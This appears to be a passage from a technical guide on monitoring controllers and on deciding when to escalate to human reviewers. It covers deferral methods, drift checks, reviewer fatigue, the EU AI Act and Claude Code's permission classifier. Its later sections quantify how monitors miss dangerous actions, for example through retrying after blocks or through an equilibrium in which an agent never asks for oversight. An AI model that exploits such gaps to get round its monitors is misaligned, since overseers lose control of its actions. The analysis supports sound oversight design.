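Randomising interventions breaks the loop. At each suspicious point, the software intervenes with 5% probability, regardless of the controller's output, and records that probability. This produces about 95 interventions, enough for the algorithm to choose correctly if harm follows 4% of them, the true rate. Randomising also removes confounding from these cases.

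The 95 interventions incur a penalty of 190 units and prevent 5.7 harms on average, a net gain of 380 units. If the intervention turned out to be useless, the developer would have lost 190 units by testing it. One round may not be enough, because about a third of the time five or more of the 95 cases end in harm, which puts the intervention's score below that of continuing. Pooling two such logs reduces the chance of the wrong choice to about 14%.

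Once the successor intervenes at every suspicious point, the log has the opposite gap, because it no longer records what happens when nobody intervenes. Randomly withholding intervention at 5% of these points would lead to 5.7 extra harms per log, so the same ethical limits apply as in a trial that withholds help.

### Drift and late labels

Risks can also change after the controller is trained. In the running example, a routine point carries a risk of 0.1%, and intervening halves it. If a new kind of attack raised that risk above 4%, intervening at routine points would become worthwhile, but a controller trained on the old log would still not intervene.

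*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a deployed classifier and chooses among responses ranging from recalibration to retraining. It aims to keep errors plus λ times the cost of the responses low. The system compares recent inputs with older ones, tracks changes in the classifier's confidence and calibration, and estimates which kind of drift is occurring.

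A separate safety check uses true labels, which arrive late. The system picks recent cases uniformly at random, requests their labels and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate:

$$U_t = \hat R_t + \text{rad}(n_t, \delta)$$

Here $\hat R_t$ is the error rate among the $n_t$ labelled cases, and the second term is a margin that shrinks as $n_t$ grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate stays below $U_t$ at every check. If $U_t$ exceeds a chosen limit, the system stops relying on the classifier, hands cases over, for example to a person, and schedules retraining or a return to an older version.

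In this design, uncertainty is a reason not to carry on as before. Having too few labels widens the margin, which triggers the handover. Pessimistic training can have the opposite effect, because having few logged interventions makes the controller less likely to intervene.

The researchers tested several responses on a stream of pathology images that moves from one hospital to another. The error rate limit was 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps late.

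| Response | Safety violations | Total cost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 46 | 3.2 | 210 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 | 96 |
| Adapt continuously | 3 | 58.0 | 74 |
| Choose responses, no safety check | 7 | 18.7 | 98 |
| Choose responses, with safety check | 0 | 24.6 | 62 |

The alarm-only system detected the drift almost as quickly as the full system (22 steps against 20), so most of the difference between them arose after detection. Results were similar on a second set of images, with one violation, and on an artificial stream, with none. But the published comparison gives no uncertainty intervals, and none of the tests involved a controller that monitors an agent or a patient.

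The safety check would need changes for rare harms. A 20% limit is far too loose where adverse outcomes occur in 0.2% of cases. General-purpose margins are also wide. After 1,000 labels without an error, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for a single check, gives an upper bound of 3.9% on the error rate, thirteen times the 0.3% from the $3/n$ rule. Lamaakal and colleagues allow separate random samples within groups fixed in advance, so a developer could use more of the labels on suspicious and severe points.

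Late labels cause a further delay. If harm usually appears after a month, today's limit describes the controller's performance a month ago. Comparing inputs is faster but detects only dangers that look different. If familiar-looking cases become more dangerous, the change becomes visible only when the labels arrive. Until then, the best signs may come from staff who report near misses or stop a process that the controller had left alone.

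## Deciding which cases go to a human reviewer

A controller can continue, intervene, or escalate the case to a human reviewer. Escalating takes up the reviewer's time and delays the decision, so it is worthwhile only when the reviewer is likely enough to make a better choice than the controller.

### What a review is worth

In the running example, half of the 1,900 suspicious points are mild and half are serious. Intervening prevents 3 units of harm at a mild point and 9 at a serious one, but the controller can't tell them apart. At the usual cost of 2 units, intervening is right at both, so a reviewer couldn't improve the decisions. If the only available intervention were a heavier one that cost 5 units, such as shutting down the whole task, it would gain 4 units at a serious point and lose 2 at a mild one.

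Without a reviewer, the controller does best by intervening at every suspicious point, which gains 1 unit a case on average. A perfect reviewer would intervene only at the serious points and gain 2. A review is therefore worth up to 1 unit. If the time and delay of a review lose more than that, the controller should intervene without asking.

Mistakes lower the value. If the reviewer judges each kind of case correctly with probability $a$, the average gain is

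$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(9-5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-a)\,(3-5) = 3a - 1$$

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time gains 1.4 units, 0.4 more than intervening everywhere. A reviewer who is right two thirds of the time brings no improvement, and a less accurate one does worse than intervening everywhere.

In general, the controller should escalate when

$$G(s) - k > \max\{\,b(s) - c,\; 0\,\}$$

where $G(s)$ is the expected gain from following the reviewer's decision and $k$ is the cost of the review, including the delay. The right-hand side is what the controller can gain on its own. For the mixed suspicious points, the value of a free and perfect review depends on the cost of intervening:

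| Cost of intervening | Best action without review | Gain without review | Gain with perfect review | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Intervene | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Intervene | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Intervene | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Either | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Continue | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Human review is most valuable where intervening and continuing look equally good. It has no value where one action is right for every case, however much harm is at stake.

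All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell mild cases from serious ones. A reviewer who sees only the fields the controller already has will often do no better than the controller, so the review screen needs to give the reviewer access to the patient, the repository or another source of the missing fact.

### Why a learned escalation rule asks too rarely

A developer could let the controller learn when to escalate the same way it learns when to intervene, but the escalation rule would have the same biases. If the objective deducts 0.5 units for a review when it should deduct 0.1, the controller will skip every review at the suspicious points, because an 80% reviewer adds only 0.4.

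Rarity does more damage. Suppose the log contains 950 heavy interventions at suspicious points, 931 cases left alone and only 19 reviews, all assigned at random. Reviews are free, and the reviewer is right 80% of the time. After a review, harm follows in 6.1% of cases and the reviewer has intervened in half of them, so the average cost is 8.6 units. A pessimistic algorithm that subtracts two standard errors arrives at these scores:

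- review: −8.6 − 11.0 = −19.6
- intervene: −9.0 − 1.3 = −10.3
- continue: −10.0 − 2.0 = −12.0

Although reviewing is the best action, it gets the worst score. The log would need about 830 reviews before the controller chose to review a case. In practice, confounding puts reviewing at a further disadvantage, because staff tend to escalate the cases that look worst.

Randomly escalating a small share of cases adds reviews to the log, just as random intervention adds interventions, but when the advantage is as small as 0.4 units, collecting enough reviews takes a long time. Even with examples, a controller may not learn to ask. Liu and colleagues trained their controller, SURE-Act, on forced questions to the user, and it still hardly ever asked.

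### Learning to defer

The best-known method for dividing work between a model and a person is learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, start from records that contain the correct answer to each case and the expert's answer. They train a classifier $h$ together with a rule $r$ that equals 1 when the case goes to the expert, so as to minimise

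$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\} + \mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $m$ the expert's. The best rule defers whenever

$$\max_{y} P(y\mid x) \;\le\; P(m=y\mid x)$$

that is, whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. If asking has a cost, the expert has to be better by at least that much.

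Computers can't minimise this loss efficiently, so Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more class and train the network with a modified version of the usual classification loss. On cases that the expert got right, the loss rewards both the correct answer and deferring. Setting α, the weight on the reward for the correct answer, below 1 makes deferral more common. Training classification and deferral together lets a small model specialise. If the expert handles one group of patients perfectly, the classifier can fit only the others.

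A rule that only counts errors suits a controller badly because harm is rare. At suspicious points, answering "no harm" is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who catches 80% of the harms and clears 80% of the harmless cases is right only 80% of the time, so the rule would never send that reviewer anything. Mozannar and Sontag also derive the version a controller needs, which sets a separate penalty for each decision in each case.

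Two further weaknesses concern the method's assumptions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that losses of this family are not "realizable H-consistent", meaning that even when the chosen type of model could represent a perfect division of labour, minimising the loss may not find it. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) lists a fixed human who does not learn among the method's defining assumptions. But real reviewers change with their workload, which depends on the deferral rule.

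#### Deferring when only one outcome is on record

A log of actions rarely records which action was best. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) covers the easier situation in which developers know how every treatment would have turned out. It sets the reward for deferring to the reward of the doctor's choice plus a constant, λ_defer. A positive constant is a bonus for deferring and a negative one is a penalty, so developers can adjust it to make the policy defer more or less often. When the policy deferred more than 40% of cases, the gap between its performance and the doctors' on the remaining cases widened, as one would expect if it had kept the cases it handled best.

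*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) addresses the harder situation, where the log shows only the action the staff took and the outcome. The method learns a treatment policy and how to divide cases between that policy and the staff. It works if the log contains everything the staff based their decisions on.

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives a toy example in which a system wrongly stops deferring to staff because the records omit something the staff can see. Patients who look identical in the records belong to two equally common types. Treating the first type gains 2 units, and withholding treatment from the second gains 1. The wrong choice gains nothing for either type. Staff can see the type and choose correctly 80% of the time, which gains 1.2 units on average, while treating everyone gains 1.0. But 80% of the treated patients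 in the log are of the first type, so treating everyone appears to gain 1.6. A system that relies on the log therefore treats everyone instead of deferring to staff, and loses 0.2 units per patient on average.

Gao and Yin's remedy uses the same limit Γ on hidden confounding as Kallus and Zhou. At Γ = 4, the correct value here, treating everyone might gain as little as 1.0 units, so the cases stay with the staff. Pessimism leads to more escalation in this design because staff made every decision in the log, which leaves only the algorithm's results uncertain. In a log from an automated system with 19 reviews, the reviewers' results are the uncertain ones. A developer should check whose performance the log measures before choosing a pessimistic method.

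#### Deferring in time

A process with many steps adds the question of whether to ask now or later. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deferring at the next step at the earliest. Their method, SLTD, fits many plausible models of the process to the log and defers when

$$P\left(V_{\text{automatic now}} < V_{\text{expert now}} - k\right) > \tau$$

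Both values are calculated assuming the same mixture of automatic and expert decisions afterwards. The probability is the share of plausible models in which the inequality holds, and the developer sets the threshold τ.

In one test on an invented process, harm occurred only in the sixth state, but the automatic policy made its mistakes in states two to four. SLTD deferred in those earlier states. A version that used only the next reward deferred in the sixth, too late to prevent the harm. For the best-tuned version of each method, the table gives the average value achieved (higher is better) and, in brackets, the share of steps deferred.

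| Who decides | Invented process | Diabetes simulator | HIV records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic policy alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| Defer on the next reward | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) |
| SLTD | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) |

Looking ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes simulator, where treatments take effect quickly. On the HIV records, SLTD's lead over the expert was within the margin of error. The experts were simulated policies or treatment rules, so the experiments did not test whether a clinician would respond well to being called early.

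The threshold τ can cause under-escalation because it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose that asking a human would save 100 units under one in ten plausible models and nothing under the rest, and that a review costs 2 units. Asking gains 8 units on average, but a controller with a τ of 10% or more would not ask.

### Triggers that the controller cannot learn away

A controller can learn from either its objective or its log not to call a human, so fixed rules that training can't weaken should send some cases to a reviewer. Four kinds of case justify such a rule.

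- Thin coverage. The running example's pessimistic controller needed about 53 logged interventions at suspicious points, so a count below 50 would be a reasonable trigger there.
- An estimate whose interval straddles the threshold. With 950 examples of each action, the estimated benefit at suspicious points is 6 units, give or take 2.3. That is clearly above a cost of 2, but the interval includes a cost of 5.
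- Severe or irreversible harm, such as deleting a production database or stopping a patient's drug. The trigger should depend on what the action could do, since a risk score may be wrong.
- Unfamiliar inputs, where neither the risk score nor the interval means much because nothing similar was in the training data.

The interval trigger can miss cases where a review would have value. As the log grows, the interval around the average benefit of 6 shrinks until it no longer includes 5, and the trigger stops firing. But mild and serious points are still mixed together, so a perfect review is still worth 1 unit. More data improves the estimate of the average benefit but doesn't show whether a particular case is mild or serious, and a reviewer is needed for that. The developer therefore needs the value-of-review calculation as well as the trigger.

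Fixed rules can also send reviewers more cases than they can handle. In the example, the interval trigger alone would send all 1,900 suspicious points to a person. When intervening is obviously right and has little downside, the software should intervene at once and notify someone afterwards.

### Fixing the number of reviews, or the share of misses

Some developers start from how many interruptions their staff can handle. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, do this for robots that call a person to take over the controls. The robot asks for help in two circumstances:

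1. The situation is novel. The researchers train several copies of the robot's policy on different samples of the demonstrations and measure how much their proposed actions differ.
2. The situation is risky. A separate model estimates the discounted chance that the robot will finish the task from here, and the risk is one minus that figure.

The supervisor only has to choose a budget, for example 1% of time steps. The software then sets each threshold so that 1% of the situations visited so far lie above it. To avoid rapid switching, the robot takes control back only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's.

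In a simulation, robots trained this way threaded a ring over a peg in 73 of 100 attempts without help. Robots trained by a supervisor who watched constantly and chose when to step in succeeded in 57. Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. With help available, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 attempts. Ten volunteers then each supervised three robots while playing a memory game. They achieved 9.2 successes per session with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with the next best methods, and received fewer requests for help.

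Each of the two thresholds has its own budget. Novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the nominal 1%. A quantile, like any fixed cap, also doesn't adjust to the amount of danger, so in the running example a 1% risk budget covers at most half of the points that need intervention.

Conformal risk control works from the opposite end, fixing the miss rate and letting the number of reviews vary. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). To apply it here, a developer collects $n$ past cases that needed intervention and runs the controller's risk score on each. The controller will intervene or escalate whenever the score reaches a threshold $t$. If $M(t)$ of the $n$ cases score below $t$, the developer picks the highest $t$ for which

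$$\frac{M(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The chance of missing the next such case is then at most α. For a limit of 5%, the developer needs at least 19 cases. With exactly 19, the threshold must catch all of them, and with 59 it may miss two. With fewer than 19, no threshold can guarantee the limit, so every case has to go to a person.

This holds however good or bad the score is, but only if future cases resemble the calibration cases as closely as if all of them had been shuffled together. That condition fails after drift or when an attacker adapts. The labels must also identify every case that needed intervention, including those nobody noticed at the time. Steps from the same run resemble each other, so the developer should sample whole runs rather than individual steps. The limit applies to the average miss rate over possible calibration samples, so the rate for any one sample can be higher.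 With 19 calibration cases, the true miss rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%, and with 59 the chance is still 6%.

Severe and suspicious cases need separate calibration for the same reason they need separate miss rates. The limit on the miss rate covers only cases that never reach a reviewer. If the controller fails to send 5% of dangerous cases to a reviewer, and reviewers overlook 20% of the rest, 24% go unaddressed. A developer can't set both the miss rate and the number of reviews with the same score. If the two limits conflict, the developer can improve the score, add reviewers or run fewer processes at once.

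### When the watched agent decides whether to ask

In some designs the AI agent requests its own oversight. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game with two players. At each step the agent chooses to "play" or "ask" while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Both players receive the same reward:

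$$-\lambda_{\text{viol}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{unsafe action}\} - c_{\text{ask}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{ask}\} - c_{\text{over}}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{oversee}\}$$

Their main theorem is that whenever the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human does not lose. It requires a "Markov potential game", in which one shared function tracks every gain that either player can make by changing policy, and a human who has no separate reason to like being asked. Identical rewards meet both conditions, but then the theorem adds little to the assumption that the two players want the same thing. If each player's reward can differ from a common reward by up to κ, the human may lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 400κ at γ = 0.99.

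A second theorem shows that if safe joint behaviour is possible, some pair of policies achieves it with the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the oversight alone while staying safe. In another stable outcome, the agent always plays without asking, the human always trusts, and every unsafe action goes through. Neither player gains by changing alone, because overseeing an agent that never asks lowers the human's reward and changes nothing, and asking a human who always trusts is pointless. The general guarantee that independent learners reach an equilibrium doesn't determine which one.

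In Overman and Bayati's experiments, the learners found the safe one. In a grid world with lava that the agent had not encountered in training, violations fell from about 15% to zero, with intervention at 28% of steps. The penalty was 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. With these penalties, effective oversight is worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 0.4%, so it is unsurprising that the agent asked often.

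The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant handles tools such as smart locks and trading accounts. The agent asked the human at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. But a language model played the human and learned alongside the agent, so the result shows that two models can coordinate. People who approve nearly everything would push the agent towards the equilibrium in which it never asks.

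### What reviewers do under load

Reviewers often approve nearly everything. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what looked like a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's automatic classifier blocked 89% of them.

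The testers' detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hospital staff call this pattern alarm fatigue, although testers who reached their fiftieth prompt quickly may also have been less careful. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

The overlap between what people and the classifier catch is more informative than either rate. The testers caught 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so having such reviewers check everything it passes would add very little. In the worked example, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of serious cases and never intervenes in a mild one gains 0.27 units per case, well below the 1 unit from intervening in every case.

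People miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare, even when they aren't tired. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Selective escalation helps because it raises the share of dangerous cases in the reviewer's queue, and planting cases already known to be dangerous raises it further.

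Showing the reviewer a recommendation introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A reviewer can record a first judgement before seeing the controller's recommendation, but this makes the review slower.

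People give more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Asking a person to approve a whole plan may therefore protect better than asking about each step.

Even good reviewers decide cases late when a queue builds up. Suppose one reviewer needs six minutes a case on average, cases arrive at random, and review times vary widely. The average time from arrival to decision is then 12 minutes at five cases an hour, 30 minutes at eight, an hour at nine and two hours at nine and a half. Planning for a reviewer to be busy 95% of the time leaves little idle time but causes long delays, and the delays grow longer when incidents arrive in clusters, as they tend to.

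### What happens while a case waits

If the process continues during the wait, part of the benefit of intervening is lost before the reviewer answers. At the suspicious points, losing a tenth of the benefit reduces the gain from consulting an 80% reviewer to 1.01 units, down from 1.4, which is no better than intervening at once.

Pausing avoids that loss when the process can wait. A coding agent can usually wait overnight. Hoque and colleagues' robots stood idle for an average of 26 of the session's 350 steps, which only reduced their output. But a car on a motorway can't pause, and a patient in shock gets worse during a wait. The software then has to apply one of the actions provisionally, preferably the one easier to reverse.

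Every review also needs a deadline and a default action for when nobody answers. Suppose a third of the reviews at the suspicious points time out. If the default is to continue, the average gain drops to 0.93 units, which is lower than with no reviews at all. If the default is to intervene, the average gain is 1.27 units.

Stopping by default can cause harm. A half-finished database migration may leave records unusable, and sudden braking can cause a crash. Refusing to answer a person in a medical emergency withholds urgent help. The developer should estimate the expected harm of stopping at each stage of the process and, where stopping is dangerous, design a safe point that the process can reach before it stops. If no reviewers are available at night, the system should start fewer risky processes then.

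### A deployed example: permission decisions in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with automatic ones. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 24 March 2026, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its three tiers. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder. A classifier checks everything else in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case before deciding.

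| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares users about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through about ten more of every hundred overreaching actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common overreaching actions are. If ten in every 10,000 actions overreach, the second stage adds about one miss and removes 810 false alarms. If a hundred do, it adds one miss for about every 78 false alarms it removes. Anthropic doesn't publish the frequency. The 17% miss rate is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

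*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate. It attributes much of this to file edits, which the classifier never sees. The test cases were harder than normal traffic, but an attacker or an overeager agent may produce hard cases too.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software ends the process if nobody is there to ask. Isolated false alarms will almost never reach that limit, so it inconveniences users little. But only blocked actions count toward it. If each dangerous attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, before any escalation or without one. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure could be higher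 or lower.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Human review is very useful in these cases because only the user knows what they meant, and a single specific question would settle the matter. Some rules now apply regardless of the classifier's judgement. For example, it may never approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants that has to do it by hand or switch auto mode off.

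Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its own study suggests that these reviews work only if they are few and the reviewers are attentive.

### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to

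- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse it, and
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no miss rate. But a reviewer who has six seconds per case and cannot stop the process would be very unlikely to satisfy it. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. A monitor for an agent that screens job applicants may well fall under the rules, while one for an agent that tidies a programmer's files probably doesn't.

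These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

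### An escalation specification

The following page lists what a developer should decide and write down before release. The right-hand column gives the answers for the running example, where the heavier intervention carries a penalty of 5 units and the process can pause.

| Item | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a review | Reviewers' measured accuracy, and the full cost of a review | 80% right, worth 0.4 units, so a review may cost at most 0.4 |
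| Fixed triggers | Rules that training can't change | Fewer than 50 logged cases of either action, an interval that includes the cost, irreversible actions, unfamiliar inputs |
| Act first, notify later | Cases too clear or too urgent for a review | Severe points: intervene at once |
| Miss limit | One limit per level of severity, with its calibration sample | 5% at severe points, from at least 59 labelled runs |
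| Random reviews | A share of ordinary cases, with the probability on record | 1% of suspicious points |
| Capacity | Cases per reviewer per hour, and the longest acceptable wait | 8 an hour at six minutes each, average wait 30 minutes |
| Queue order | What goes first | Largest expected loss per minute of waiting |
| What the reviewer sees | Evidence beyond the controller's own inputs | Full history and affected systems, with the recommendation shown after a first judgement |
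| During the wait | Pause, continue with limits, or intervene provisionally | Pause at the last safe point |
| No answer | Deadline and default action | Intervene after one hour, because the average benefit of 6 exceeds 5 |
| Overload | What changes when the queue is too long | Start no new tasks, and never raise the thresholds automatically |
| Reviewer checks | Planted cases, breaks, minimum detection rate | One planted case in twenty, a break after 50 decisions, retraining below 75% |
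| Authority | Who can override the controller and stop the process | Every reviewer on duty |
| Records | What to log for each escalation | Trigger, information shown, decision, waiting time, outcome |
| Owner | Who reviews these settings, and when | A named person, monthly and after every serious miss |
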